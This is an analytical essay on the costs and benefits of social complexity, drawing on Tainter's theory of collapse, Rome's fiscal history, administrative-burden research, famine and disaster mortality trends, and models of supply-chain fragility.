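Testing what people know gives more direct evidence. *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change* reports an international survey in which more than 70 per cent of participants said they could explain climate change, but only 41 per cent identified the correct definition and explanation. Participants chose each answer from three options, so some of the correct answers were probably guesses. The gap was smaller for healthy nutrition, which more than 70 per cent said they could explain and at least 63 per cent identified correctly.

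*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that search engines and AI may strengthen the illusion of understanding, because people can mistake what they could look up for what they know. Education does not necessarily remove it. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study in which graduates overrated their ability to explain topics from their own field, but not everyday topics such as how Wi-Fi works.

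### Who has to deal with the complexity?

Overestimating how well you understand a zip does little harm, because the manufacturer has already made the mechanism work. Engineers can also hide much more complex mechanisms from users. A public defibrillator, for example, analyses a patient's heart rhythm, gives spoken instructions and delivers a shock only if one is needed, so a passer-by with no medical training can use it.

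Mises Wire's *The More Complex the Society, The Less Government Control We Need*, an article from an American free-market institute, argues that complexity can make individual lives simpler. A person in the distant past might have had to build a house, grow food, make shoes and fight off attackers. The writer can do none of these things and manages well.

But organisations can leave their users to deal with the complexity. The American tax authority has estimated that an individual return takes about 13 hours on average, including record-keeping. Estonia's tax office fills in most people's returns from records it already holds, and many people can check and confirm theirs within minutes. Estonia's tax rules are also simpler, so pre-filled returns explain only part of the difference.

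An organisation has a reason to pass work on to its users even when this wastes time overall. For example, a benefits office might save ten minutes of staff time per case by making each of 100,000 applicants spend an extra hour collecting documents. The applicants would spend 100,000 hours to save the office about 17,000, but only the saving would appear in the office's budget.

### One minister and twenty floods

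Voters could tell the government to redesign the form, but they may be less able to make it govern a complex society well, because the people at the top have limited minds too. In *Human Civilization II*, a chapter of a textbook on complex systems, the physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam argues that a strictly hierarchical organisation cannot, as a whole, behave in more complex ways than the person who controls it. Complexity means roughly how many different things the organisation can do. Thousands of subordinates can carry out an order on a huge scale, but if all coordination has to come from the top, they cannot coordinate anything too complicated for the leader to work out.

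Suppose 20 districts flood at once, and each needs boats, sandbags or evacuation. There are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations of responses. A minister who sends every district the same order has only three to choose from. If she considers each district separately, she can choose any combination, but at an hour per decision the last district waits 20 hours. Twenty local officials could all decide within an hour. However, if one district's sandbags push the water into the next, the officials need to talk to each other, which they cannot do in a strict hierarchy.

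Central governments should therefore do best at large, uniform tasks, such as paying a standard pension, and worst at tasks that differ from place to place and affect one another. Bar-Yam sees evidence that human organisations are already moving away from hierarchical control.

Real governments are rarely strict hierarchies, though. Ministers have advisers, computers and inherited rules, and they can approve a flood plan without understanding the engineering. The argument applies best to governments where one leader insists on making every important decision. It also gives no simple way to tell when a particular government has reached its limit.

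Bar-Yam also argues that if civilisation has become more complex than any individual, nobody can fully understand it, so we can't trust anyone to decide whose rights to sacrifice for its benefit. This is a good reason to be wary of people who claim to know what society as a whole needs, including those who are certain it needs fewer rules.

### More regulation or less?

Mises Wire retells a dispute between Leonard Read, who founded the Foundation for Economic Education, and a college president who attended one of its seminars. The president thought free markets had suited the simple conditions of a century earlier. He said it seemed axiomatic that "the more complex the society, the greater the need for government control".

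Read imagined a society of just two people, himself and one other. He argued that even if he were as wise as any recent American president, he would not be competent to dictate what the other person should invent, how long to work or whom to trade with. He would be even less competent to control a roomful of people, let alone a nation. Read concluded that the more complex an economy is, the more it should rely on people acting freely.

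This is a strong argument against officials who want to decide what everyone makes and earns, but not against most regulation. An official can ban lead in household paint without knowing who will buy it or what colour they want. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek himself accepted limits on working hours and bans on certain poisonous substances.

Complexity can even increase the need for rules of this kind. A farmer could inspect a neighbour's plough before buying it, but a patient cannot test a new drug. If a competent regulator has tested it, the patient has the kind of reason to trust it that Hardwig thought a layperson needs. So as a society becomes more complex, the case for general safety standards gets stronger, even though the case for detailed central planning weakens. But standards also need inspectors, forms and procedures, which can create problems.

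### When nobody can change the decision

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas worried that people were making fewer and fewer decisions by talking to one another. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), he distinguished the "lifeworld" from "systems". The lifeworld is the everyday life of families, neighbourhoods and public debate, where people coordinate by giving reasons and reaching an understanding. Systems, mainly markets and government administration, coordinate people through money and official power. For example, a grocer and a customer need to agree only on the price to trade.

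Habermas thought that modern societies need systems, because nobody could organise the production of food and housing through discussion alone. He objected when money and administration displaced discussion in areas that depend on it, such as bringing up children. He called this the colonisation of the lifeworld. Welfare offices were one of his examples, because they have to fit people's lives into legal categories. An old man whose main problem is loneliness may receive three hours of cleaning a week, because the office has a category for cleaning but none for company.

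The philosopher Nancy Fraser (1985) objected that money and power had always shaped family life. Many wives depended on their husbands' wages and had little say in how to spend them. A welfare payment could make a woman answerable to an office but also allow her to leave a violent husband. We need to know who took part in shared decisions before concluding that administration has displaced them.

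In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the writer Dan Davies describes a more specific problem. An organisation can make decisions that no identifiable person has to answer for, an arrangement he calls an "accountability sink". For example, a passenger who loses his seat on an overbooked flight can complain to the employee at the gate, but she did not make the policy and cannot change it, and the managers who made it never hear from him. Davies emphasises this lack of feedback because an organisation cannot correct a bad policy if complaints never reach anyone who can change it.

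Davies draws on cybernetics, the study of control and communication. One of its principles, from the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, is that a controller needs enough different responses to match the variety of problems it faces. An employee who can only repeat the policy gives the same response to a passenger going on holiday as to one going to his mother's funeral.

Rigid rules can also protect people. An official who cannot make exceptions cannot sell them or reserve them for friends. Letting people appeal to somebody who can overturn a decision would preserve much of this protection, especially if that person has to publish reasons. It would also help if managers had to track successful appeals, because a large number suggests that the rule itself is wrong.

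### What a difficult form costs

Researchers have measured some of the harm that complicated procedures do. In *Administrative Burden* (2018), Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan divide the burden into three kinds of cost:

- **Learning costs:** finding out that a benefit exists and whether one qualifies.
- **Compliance costs:** filling in forms, collecting documents and attending interviews.
- **Psychological costs:** stress, stigma and the loss of control over one's own affairs.

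The economists Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo (2019) studied about 30,000 elderly people in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for help with buying food but did not receive it. Over nine months, 6 per cent of those who were not contacted enrolled. Telling people that they probably qualified raised this to 11 per cent, and also offering help with the application raised it to 18 per cent. Most people still did not enrol even when offered this help, so difficult forms can't be the only obstacle.

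The wording of a letter can also affect whether people respond. Saurabh Bhargava and Dayanand Manoli (2015) worked with the American tax authority to write to 35,050 people who had not claimed a tax credit for low earners. About 14 per cent responded to a complicated notice, and about 23 per cent to a simpler one.

Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li (2019) found that closing local Social Security offices, which help people apply for disability benefits, reduced the number of recipients in the surrounding areas by 16 per cent but applications by only 10 per cent. The closures therefore kept out many people who would have qualified. The effect was largest among people with little education and those with moderately severe conditions.

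Some economists defend making benefits somewhat inconvenient to claim, because people who don't need them may not bother to apply. An experiment in Indonesia by Vivi Alatas and colleagues (2016) supports this. Recipients were poorer in villages where people had to apply for aid than in villages where officials enrolled people automatically using the same test of wealth. Many better-off people did not apply because they expected to fail the test. But making it slightly harder to apply did not target aid any better. A simple application may therefore be useful where many people clearly do not qualify, but a difficult one is likely to exclude people because they are ill or read poorly.

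### Do people feel less in control?

If complex systems were taking control away from people, we might expect people to notice. Psychologists have studied a related belief, called locus of control, since the 1960s. People with an internal locus believe their own efforts mostly determine what happens to them, while those with an external locus believe luck or powerful people do.

Jean Twenge and colleagues (2004) combined results from 97 samples of American college students (18,310 people) and 41 samples of children aged 9 to 14. Between 1960 and 2002, scores became about 0.80 standard deviations more external, so the average student in 2002 was more external than 80 per cent of students in the early 1960s. Many more young Americans went to college by 2002, so the students were probably a less select group. But the children's scores also changed substantially, and nearly all children went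 to school throughout the period.

Ronald Inglehart and colleagues (2008) analyzed national surveys from 1981 to 2007 that asked people to rate, from 1 to 10, how much freedom of choice and control they had over the way their lives turned out. Average ratings rose in most of the countries with enough data. The researchers attributed this to economic growth, democracy and greater social tolerance.

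Both findings can be true, partly because they come from different questions. The standard test for students covers the world in general as well as their own lives. One item, for example, is about whether ordinary citizens can influence the government or a few powerful people run everything. A young woman in 2002 may have had far more choice than her grandmother about work and marriage, yet been more certain that politicians would ignore her. The places and periods differ too. Twenge studied young Americans from 1960 onward, while many of the countries in Inglehart's surveys became richer or more democratic after 1981.

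Changes in people's sense of control also differ by age. *Cohort Differences in Adult-Life Trajectories of Internal and External Control Beliefs* (Gerstorf, Drewelies and colleagues, 2019) cites research that compared Americans with people of the same age about two decades earlier. Adults aged 23 to 39 felt more constrained than their predecessors, while those aged 65 to 75 felt less constrained, so a national average could hide both changes.

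Their own study followed 2,450 Germans born mostly in the first half of the twentieth century. By their estimates, people born in 1945 felt more able at age 70 to bring about what they wanted than people born in 1925, by about a third of a standard deviation. Those born in 1945 were also less inclined to believe that powerful people controlled their lives, by about 0.4 standard deviations. This belief had been more common among women than men, but the gap was much smaller in the later generations.

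Differences in education, health, mental ability, sex and marital history accounted for about 44 per cent of the generational difference in how much people felt they could get what they wanted. Schools and hospitals may therefore have made people feel more in control, even though few patients understand how a hospital works. But people born later also answered the questions later, so some of the difference may reflect when they were asked rather than when they were born. The older generations had also lived through Nazi rule and the Second World War, and some through the First, which could alone have made them feel powerless.

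More recent results suggest that the upward trend does not hold everywhere. In 2024, Gallup found that 72 per cent of Americans were satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives, compared with a median of 86 per cent across OECD countries.

These differences are hard to explain by complexity alone, because people in countries with a similar range of occupations and institutions can give very different answers. Gerstorf and colleagues cite a 2011 survey in which 36 per cent of American adults agreed that success in life is determined by forces outside our control, compared with 72 per cent in Germany.

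## When does further complexity cost more than it returns?

A country can have institutions that people trust and can correct, and still have more of them than their benefits justify. Tainter based his theory of collapse on this possibility, defining collapse as a rapid, substantial loss of an established level of complexity, within a few decades at most. Because his reasoning weighs costs against benefits, it is also relevant to ordinary decisions about whether to add another office or rule.

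### Solving one problem after another

In Tainter's account, societies survive by solving problems, usually by adding something, such as irrigation works after bad harvests or an army to fight raiders. Each addition takes energy and labour, because farmers have to feed the engineers, soldiers and clerks as well as themselves. People also tend to try the easiest solution first. Villagers will water the fields beside the river before they dig a canal across the valley. Later solutions need more energy and labour for the same benefit, so the marginal return on complexity falls.

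Much of the extra spending only restores what people had before. Suppose farmers once grew 2,000 calories per person a day without administrators. If the soil deteriorates, they may need officials and canals to get back to 2,000. They eat no better, but now they have officials to support. Spending on earlier solutions also tends to continue, since governments rarely shrink their armies and old monuments still need repairs.

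Eventually, running costs use up the grain stores and spare revenue that once covered emergencies. A drought or invasion that the society could have survived earlier may then destroy it. Its members also have less reason to keep it intact. If taxes rise while the roads decay, a province may do better alone, and overtaxed peasants may not bother to resist an invader.

Tainter doubted that a society could stop adding complexity at the best point, because new problems keep arising and crowded farmers can't move away from them as foragers can. Competition between states makes stopping even harder. Two neighbouring states that both double their armies are no safer than before, but neither can risk cutting back alone.

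### The total and the margin

People can disagree about complexity even when they accept the same figures. Suppose each unit of complexity costs 1, and C units bring a total benefit of 10√C. The net gain is then 10√C − C.

| Units of complexity (and total cost) | Total benefit | Net gain | Benefit from the last unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 10.00 |
| 9 | 30 | 21 | 1.72 |
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 1.01 |
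| 64 | 80 | 16 | 0.63 |
| 81 | 90 | 9 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.50 |

The total benefit keeps rising up to 100 units, but the net gain peaks at 25 and falls to zero at 100. At 64 units, defenders and critics of the existing institutions can both be right. People are better off with the institutions than with none, but the last unit cost 1 and brought only 0.63, and going back to 25 units would raise the net gain from 16 to 25. The smaller net gain also leaves less for emergencies. It would cover a war that cost 20 at 25 units, but not at 64.

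The example also shows a weakness in the theory. The marginal return falls from the first unit, yet each of the first 25 units is worth adding, because a declining return is harmless as long as it exceeds the cost. Tainter, however, thought that societies become increasingly vulnerable once marginal returns begin to decline. He also believed that total benefits eventually fall, for example when taxes ruin the farms that pay them. To show that a society has become too complex, we need evidence that its latest additions cost more than they bring, which is much harder to find than evidence of declining returns.

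### Farms and offices

Tainter based much of his argument about farming on the work of the economist Ester Boserup (1965). She held that as populations grow, farmers rest their land for shorter periods. These range from up to 25 years, which lets the forest grow back between periods of cultivation, to almost no rest when farmers harvest more than one crop a year. Shorter rests produce more food per hectare but less per hour of work, because farmers must spend more time preparing, fertilising and irrigating the soil.

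His figures for American dairy farms can be used to compare average and marginal returns. Between 1850 and 1910, the time farmers spent on each cow rose from 77 to 141 hours a year, and its annual yield rose from 2,371 to 3,570 pounds of milk. Average output fell from 31 to 25 pounds an hour, but each extra hour added only about 19 pounds. Some of the extra time went on winter milking and meeting stricter hygiene rules, and output in pounds doesn't measure the benefit of having cleaner milk and a fresh supply in winter.

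The best-known figures on administration come from the writer C. Northcote Parkinson. In 1914, Britain's navy had 542 ships and 4,366 Admiralty officials and clerks. By 1967, it had 114 ships and 33,574 officials and clerks. Parkinson blamed self-serving bureaucrats. Tainter pointed out that the ratio of administrators to production workers had also grown in private industry, where waste reduces profits, and argued instead that complex organisations need more coordination. The number of ships is a poor measure of what the officials achieved, though, because a nuclear submarine of the 1960s took far more work to design and supply than a destroyer of 1914.

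Average returns can be misleading, as health care shows. Americans spent 3.3 per cent of national income on health in 1930, when life expectancy was 59.7 years, and 10.5 per cent in 1982, when it was 74.5. Tainter divided life expectancy by the share of income spent and concluded that the productivity of health care had fallen by more than 57 per cent. But his calculation includes the years people would have lived without medicine. The marginal return is more favourable, since spending an extra 7.2 per cent of income was accompanied by a gain of almost 15 years. Even if better food and sanitation account for half of that gain, many people would consider the rest worth the extra spending.

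### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Tainter thought research follows the same pattern, because scientists make the cheap, general discoveries first. The basic research behind penicillin cost no more than $20,000. Between 1930 and 1954, American industry increased its research staff 5.6-fold, but corporations obtained only 23 per cent more patents in the late 1950s than in the late 1930s.

In the influential paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the growth rate of various technologies with the number of researchers working on them. Engineers have doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years since the early 1970s, but by the 2010s maintaining that pace took 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start. The economists estimated that research productivity across the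 American economy had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s.

Part of this fall comes from measuring progress in percentages. Doubling the capacity of a 1971 chip meant adding about 2,300 transistors, while doubling that of a 2014 chip meant adding more than a billion. Percentages help us judge whether growth can continue at the same rate, but not whether research is worth its cost.

Teresa Fort and colleagues replied more directly in *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025). They followed American firms for 46 years and found that patents per researcher had risen, and that the link between patents and a firm's growth had stayed fairly stable. Growth had slowed for reasons unrelated to patenting. The rise in patents per researcher contradicts the trend Tainter reported, although changes in law and business strategy since the 1980s have encouraged firms to patent more.

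A similar dispute concerns the quality of discoveries. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023) examined 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and found that new work had become less likely to displace the work it built on. Vincent Holst and colleagues (2024) argued that much of the decline was an artefact, because the database lacked the reference lists of many older papers, which made those papers look highly original.

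Societies may be doing too little research even if ideas are getting harder to find. Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers (2020) estimated that the benefits of innovation are several times its cost, even under cautious assumptions. Their figure is an average, so the return on the last dollar is probably lower, but it would have to be much lower before cutting research made sense.

### Rome's running costs

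Rome is Tainter's most detailed historical case. At first, conquest paid for itself. In 167 BC the Romans seized Macedonia's treasury and stopped taxing themselves. Annexing Pergamon, in what is now western Turkey, doubled the state's budget to 200 million sesterces in 130 BC, and the conquest of Syria in 63 BC helped raise it to 340 million.

Rome could seize each conquered state's treasury only once, but it had to pay for garrisons and governors for centuries. By the reign of Augustus, the first emperor, the Romans had taken most of the rich lands around the Mediterranean. Their remaining neighbours were either too strong to conquer, like the Parthians in Persia, or too poor to be worth conquering, like many of the Germanic peoples. Later emperors therefore had to run the empire on annual taxes, mostly from farming.

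This worked in ordinary years but left little for emergencies. Marcus Aurelius (161–180) began his reign with a surplus of 675 million denarii (silver coins). An epidemic and long frontier wars used it up, and he had to auction palace valuables. Emperors also shifted costs to the future by putting less silver in their coins. The denarius was about 92 per cent silver under Nero (54–68) and 58 per cent under Septimius Severus (193–211). By the 260s, a newer coin that was supposed to be worth two denarii contained less than 5 per cent.

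After fifty years of civil war and invasion, Diocletian (284–305) rescued the empire by making it more complex. He and Constantine enlarged the army from about 400,000 soldiers to between 500,000 and 600,000. Diocletian may also have doubled the bureaucracy, and he shared power among four rulers, each with his own court. These changes brought in no new treasure or larger harvests, so taxpayers paid more just to keep what they had.

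The Roman government taxed land whether or not anybody farmed it. Small owners owed about a third of their crop in tax. If they lost their land to a creditor after a bad year, they usually stayed on as tenants and paid half the crop in rent. Constantine forbade tenants to leave. In some provinces, farmers abandoned a third or more of the arable land. By the fifth century, some peasants welcomed the invaders and many more did nothing to stop them. The last western emperor lost his throne in 476.

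Archaeologists have since cast doubt on the idea that taxes ruined farming. The historian Peter Heather, in *The Fall of the Roman Empire* (2005), draws on surveys showing that the countryside prospered in much of the empire during the fourth century, when taxes were already high. He attributes the fall more to the Huns, whose advance drove other peoples across the frontier, and to the loss of rich provinces such as North Africa. If he is right, the western empire ran out of money mainly because invaders took the land it taxed. The eastern empire had much the same institutions and survived. Tainter attributes its survival partly to its greater wealth and shorter northern frontier, so even on his account complexity alone did not determine which half fell.

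### Is complexity to blame?

The burdens and benefits of complexity are very hard to measure. Tainter admitted that no ancient society left records good enough for a quantitative test, and that he had chosen his modern examples to illustrate declining returns. Without a common unit, nobody can say how many clerks a fair trial is worth, or whether a given society is at 25 units of complexity or 64.

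Computer models avoid this problem by simplifying it away. Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience*, simulated 400 people, all of them labourers at first. Whenever output per person fell below a minimum, the model turned one labourer into an administrator, who produced nothing but made the labourers connected to him more productive. Total output was:

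E = R(L + C^1.05)

Here R is the quality of that period's resources, L is the number of labourers without an administrator and C is the number with one. If R is 1, then 400 labourers working alone produce 400. If 10 administrators could reach all of the other 390, output would be about 526. With 100 administrators and 300 labourers, it would be 399, slightly less than with no administrators.

In the simulations, administrators helped at first, but their number kept growing until nobody was left to produce anything and the society collapsed. Letting people occasionally switch roles at random delayed the collapse. This result follows largely from the basic model's assumption that administrators cannot be dismissed. It shows that the theory is consistent, but not that real governments behave this way.

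Inventions and new sources of energy can also raise the returns on complexity. As the English cut down their forests, they turned to coal, which was dirtier and more expensive than wood. Miners had to dig deeper, and the mines flooded. Returns seemed to be declining, but the flooding led engineers to develop the steam engine, which helped start the industrial revolution. Tainter uses this example himself and accepts that new energy can reverse a decline, but he thinks returns will eventually fall again. Since he doesn't say when, two centuries of growth can't prove him wrong, and his theory is of little use for predicting what will happen to any particular country.

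Falling returns may also have a simpler cause, the depletion of natural resources. In *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse*, Bardi, Falsini and Perissi (2018) modelled a society that uses up natural resources to build an economy, which in turn supports a bureaucracy. Both grow while resources are plentiful and shrink when resources run low, usually faster than they grew. The researchers present this as support for Tainter, because production in their model rises and falls with the size of the bureaucracy in a way that resembles his curve. But depletion causes the decline in the model, so a curve of this shape cannot show whether a state has too many officials or is running out of resources.

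Roman emperors may have debased the coinage partly for lack of silver. Bardi and colleagues note that Tainter's book never mentions the depletion of Rome's gold and silver mines in Spain, though they concede that the surviving evidence doesn't prove that depletion caused the shortage.

Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, objects that depletion cannot explain collapse by itself either. Societies face shortages throughout their history and usually respond by reorganising and inventing, which makes them more complex. The two explanations may therefore work together. A shortage creates the problem, and declining returns could explain why one more reform fails to solve it.

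### Do ordinary people lose when a society collapses?

Tainter argued that collapse can be a rational way to economise. People who pay heavily for a government that does little for them may gain by losing it. The Germanic kingdoms that replaced the western empire had cheaper administrations and were better at resisting invaders. North Africa became more prosperous under the Vandals, but its prosperity declined after the eastern empire reconquered it and brought back imperial taxes. One reason scholars see collapse as a catastrophe, he suggested, is that they study palaces and literature, which disappear.

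Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at the University of Cambridge, takes this further in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He calls societies built on domination "Goliaths" and, like James C. Scott, thinks their rulers lived off grain and other goods that were easy to seize. *The Cost of Greatness* (Kilian, 2025), a favourable review, summarises his case that many people lived better once such rulers were gone. People ate better and grew taller after the western Roman Empire fell. When the palace states of the eastern Mediterranean collapsed around 1200 BC, Greece lost its script but developed the oral poetry that became the *Iliad* and the *Odyssey*. Kemp accepts that some collapses brought violence and hunger, but says others were almost tranquil.

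Independent research supports the claim about height. Nikola Koepke and Joerg Baten (2005) collected measurements of more than 9,000 Europeans from the past two thousand years. Average height stagnated under the Roman Empire and rose in the fifth and sixth centuries. But the population had probably fallen in many places, leaving more land for each survivor. If a third of a village dies, the survivors have 50% more land each, and their children may grow taller despite the disaster.

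Other evidence points to a lower standard of living. In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), the historian Bryan Ward-Perkins showed that good pottery and tiled roofs, which even fairly humble households had used under Roman rule, became rare in much of the West. In Britain, potters stopped using the wheel for centuries. So after the collapse a peasant might have eaten more meat and paid lower taxes, but had cruder pottery and a worse roof.

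Two reviewers of Kemp's book mostly criticise other parts of it, and neither tests his claim that people lived better after a collapse. Kilian finds Kemp's arguments generally persuasive, but thinks they are valuable mainly because they change how readers see their own society, not necessarily because they are accurate. In a review for Resilience, *Goliath's Curse* (2026), the sustainability writer Ted Trainer calls Kemp's account of how states began debatable. He also dismisses remedies such as wealth taxes and debt cancellation as naive, because the rich would block them.

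That claim also depends on people being able to feed themselves. Most subjects of the Roman Empire were farmers, who still had their fields and skills after Roman taxation ended. Tainter warned that collapse would be devastating for industrial societies, where most people have neither the land nor the knowledge to grow food. Fewer than 2 per cent of American workers are employed in farming, and they depend on diesel, machinery and factory-made fertiliser. Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues (2008) estimated that such fertiliser helps feed nearly half of the world's population. Without it, there might not be enough food even if everybody in a city could get a plot of land and learn to farm it.

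Judgments of how Somalis fared after their government collapsed in 1991 can depend heavily on which years are compared. The economist Peter Leeson (2007) compared the last years of the dictatorship with the early 2000s and found that most of 18 welfare indicators had improved, including life expectancy and infant mortality. But his comparison leaves out the civil war and famine of the early 1990s, which killed more than 200,000 people. Many Somalis were also herders who could feed themselves, and the country still received foreign medicines, aid and money from relatives abroad, none of which would be available if the whole industrial world collapsed at once.

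### Simplifying on purpose

People might avoid these dangers if they could give up costly institutions before a crisis forced them to. Tainter's 1988 book gives little hope of this, but his *Problem Solving* (2000) describes an exception. In the seventh century, Arab armies took Syria and Egypt from the Byzantine Empire, the surviving eastern half of the Roman Empire. The Byzantines lost most of their revenue and could no longer afford a large professional army. In Tainter's account, the government cut soldiers' pay and gave them land in return for hereditary service, so they could largely support themselves. It also simplified the administration and used fewer coins. The empire survived, and by the early eleventh century it had regained much territory.

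Historians disagree about when soldiers received land, and whether the state gave it to them or they acquired it gradually. The government also had little choice about the change, because the money was already gone. City life and education shrank along with the bureaucracy, so the empire saved itself partly by giving up things many people valued. It is still a useful example because the government cut its costs and could still defend its people.

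Simplifying is harder when people have built their lives around an institution or technology. Girard, Rio and Couillet (2025), in *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth*, call this a ratchet effect. They want people to depend less on digital technology, and think changes started by users are more likely to succeed than plans imposed from above. One of their examples is a web server that students built from a discarded smartphone and ran on solar power. It uses little energy, but making the phone can take up to 50 chemical elements and some of the most complicated machines in the world. The server makes good use of a complex industry's discarded product, but it does not show how to do without that industry.

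The Canadian province of British Columbia has simplified its regulations on a more modest scale. In 2001, a new government had officials count every step that provincial rules required of citizens and businesses. They found more than 300,000, and the government aimed to remove a third of them within three years. For a time, ministries had to drop two requirements for each one they added. The province met its target, and the total has stayed well below its original level.

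The province's economy, which had lagged behind the rest of Canada in the 1990s, then grew faster than the national average. But the government cut income taxes sharply in the same year, and prices for the province's exports rose soon after, so the effect of fewer rules is uncertain. A count of requirements also gives the same weight to a pointless form and a vital safety check. The province left some environmental decisions to professionals hired by the companies they were supposed to check, and in 2018 an official review recommended stronger government oversight.

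## Does complexity help a society withstand shocks, or spread them?

Complex societies have many protections against disaster, such as grain reserves and flood-warning offices. They also have long supply chains and shared networks, so a fault in one place can stop work hundreds of miles away. A government that wants to simplify may be tempted to cut a grain reserve or a flood-warning office, because neither does much in an ordinary year.

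### Sharing a bad harvest

Suppose each of 100 villages loses its harvest one year in ten, independently of the others. A village on its own goes hungry about once a decade. If all 100 share their food, about ten harvests fail in a typical year and everyone eats 10 per cent less. More than 20 harvests would fail in the same year less than once in a thousand years. Insurance spreads losses in the same way. But if one drought ruins all 100 harvests, sharing doesn't help, and the villages need stored grain or trade with a place where it rained.

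Foragers spread risk too. The !Kung exchange gifts with partners as far as 200 kilometres away, whom they can visit when food or water runs short. Railways and shipping let people do something similar across continents. Comparable weather caused droughts in northern China in the 1870s and the 1920s, but the first famine killed 9 to 13 million people and the second about half a million. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) attributes much of the difference to better transport, which let relief arrive quickly.

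Markets can also create a shortage. During the Bangladesh famine of 1974, food prices soared even though the country had at least as much food per person as usual. On one account, floods led people to expect a shortage, and their panic buying and speculation then produced one.

### Deaths from famine and disaster

According to the World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality*, famines killed about 130 million people between 1870 and 1970 and fewer than 9 million between 1970 and 2022. Average deaths fell from about 1.3 million a year to 170,000, while the average world population rose from roughly 2 billion to 6 billion. The yearly death rate fell from about 65 per 100,000 people to 3. These figures are approximate, and the analysis covers only famines that killed more than 100,000 people.

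Large famines have become much less deadly, though deaths have risen again recently. They have become only slightly less common, with about five beginning per decade before 1950 and about four since. The worst famine in the data followed China's Great Leap Forward, when government policy led to about 30 million deaths between 1959 and 1961. A simpler society could hardly have caused a famine on that scale, because its rulers could not have reorganised farming across a country of more than 600 million people. War and the abuse of power cause most of the deadliest famines today, often by keeping food from people who need it.

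J. Colette Berbesque and colleagues (2014) compared societies in habitats of similar quality and found that foragers suffered less famine than farmers. Farming may have made famine worse, and modern transport and relief may since have largely solved it. The fall in famine deaths therefore doesn't show that foragers were worse protected than people in states.

Deaths from natural disasters have fallen even more steeply. PPI, an American think tank, reports an average of more than 500,000 deaths a year in the 1920s and 45,000 in the 2010s. The death rate fell by about 98 per cent, from roughly 25 per 100,000 people to 0.6. The 1920s were the worst decade on record, so starting there exaggerates the trend, but Our World in Data's *Natural Disasters* also puts the fall over the past century at more than 90 per cent. These totals include famines that followed droughts, so the two declines partly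 overlap.

Early records leave out many small disasters, as Our World in Data's *Is the number of natural disasters increasing?* explains, so the true number of deaths a century ago was probably higher and the fall since then larger. But in studies of typical disasters, missing early records exaggerate the fall. *Empirical evidence of declining global vulnerability to climate-related hazards* (Formetta and Feyen, 2019) estimated that deaths per exposed person fell about 6.5-fold between the 1980s and 2007–2016. *Inequality in human development amplifies climate-related disaster risk* (Teber, Sippel and colleagues, 2026) found a 69.8 per cent fall in the median death rate between 1990 and 2020. If officials now record more small disasters, the typical recorded disaster will look less deadly even if nobody is safer.

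A few events can also dominate a decade's death toll. Storms killed 36,652 people between 2015 and 2025, compared with 184,237 in the decade before, according to SpaceDaily. But Cyclone Nargis alone killed about 140,000 people in Myanmar in 2008, and without it the two totals would be fairly close. Disaster databases also miss most deaths from heat. The Lancet Countdown, an international research project, estimates that heat killed about 546,000 people a year in 2012–2021, many times the usual annual toll from all other natural disasters.

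Even so, the century-long decline is too large for poor records to explain. Warnings, stronger buildings and outside help all contributed. Cyclones in Bangladesh could once kill hundreds of thousands of people in a year, but recent tolls have been several orders of magnitude lower. The country was still poor when the tolls fell, which shows how much warnings and a good response can do. People in less developed places are still much less safe, though. Teber and colleagues estimated that storms were 8.2 times as deadly for people in the least developed regions as in the most developed, with an uncertainty range of about 2 to 23.

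During the Covid-19 pandemic, complexity both spread the shock and limited it. Air travel carried the virus to most countries within a few months. Laboratories and factories then produced vaccines within a year. Using a model, Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that these vaccines prevented at least 14 million deaths in their first year of use.

### A hundred essential inputs

Suppose a factory needs 100 inputs, and each is available 99 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all 100 are available is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the factory stands idle about 63 per cent of the time.

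A second independent supplier for each input would almost solve the problem. Both suppliers of an input would fail together only once in 10,000 times, and the factory could run 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent, of the time. But suppose each pair of suppliers relies on its own small firm for a vital part, and that firm causes all their failures. The two suppliers would then always fail together, and the factory could again run only 37 per cent of the time. Its managers may not know that the suppliers share a source, because they deal with the suppliers and not with the firms behind them.

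If all 200 suppliers instead depend on one power grid that works 99 per cent of the time, and nothing else fails, the factory can run 99 per cent of the time. But when the grid fails, every other factory in the country stops too. Sharing a supplier can make failures rarer for each firm but much worse for society. Stocks of parts help in either case, since a factory with a week's supply can keep running through a one-day interruption in deliveries.

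Matthew Elliott, Benjamin Golub and Matthew Leduc (2022) showed that supply networks can also fail abruptly. In their model, firms need several inputs, each of their suppliers needs inputs as well, and any link between two firms may break. A simplified version gives each firm two possible suppliers for every input. If x is the chance that a link works and r is the share of firms that can produce, then for products that need m different inputs:

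r = (1 − (1 − xr)²)ᵐ

The table gives the largest solution for products that need one input and for products that need two.

| Links that work | Firms producing, one input each | Firms producing, two inputs each |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 97% |
| 85% | 97% | 86% |
| 84% | 96% | 0% |
| 60% | 56% | 0% |
| 52% | 15% | 0% |

As links become less reliable, production of the simple goods declines gradually, while production of the more complex goods barely falls at first, then stops altogether when link reliability drops from 85 to 84 per cent. Each firm that stops deprives its customers of an input, so they stop as well, which causes further stoppages.

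Firms can spend money to make their links more reliable, but each considers its own profit, not the benefit to everyone further along the chain. Elliott and colleagues found that some networks therefore end up so fragile that a small shock can cause a collapse.

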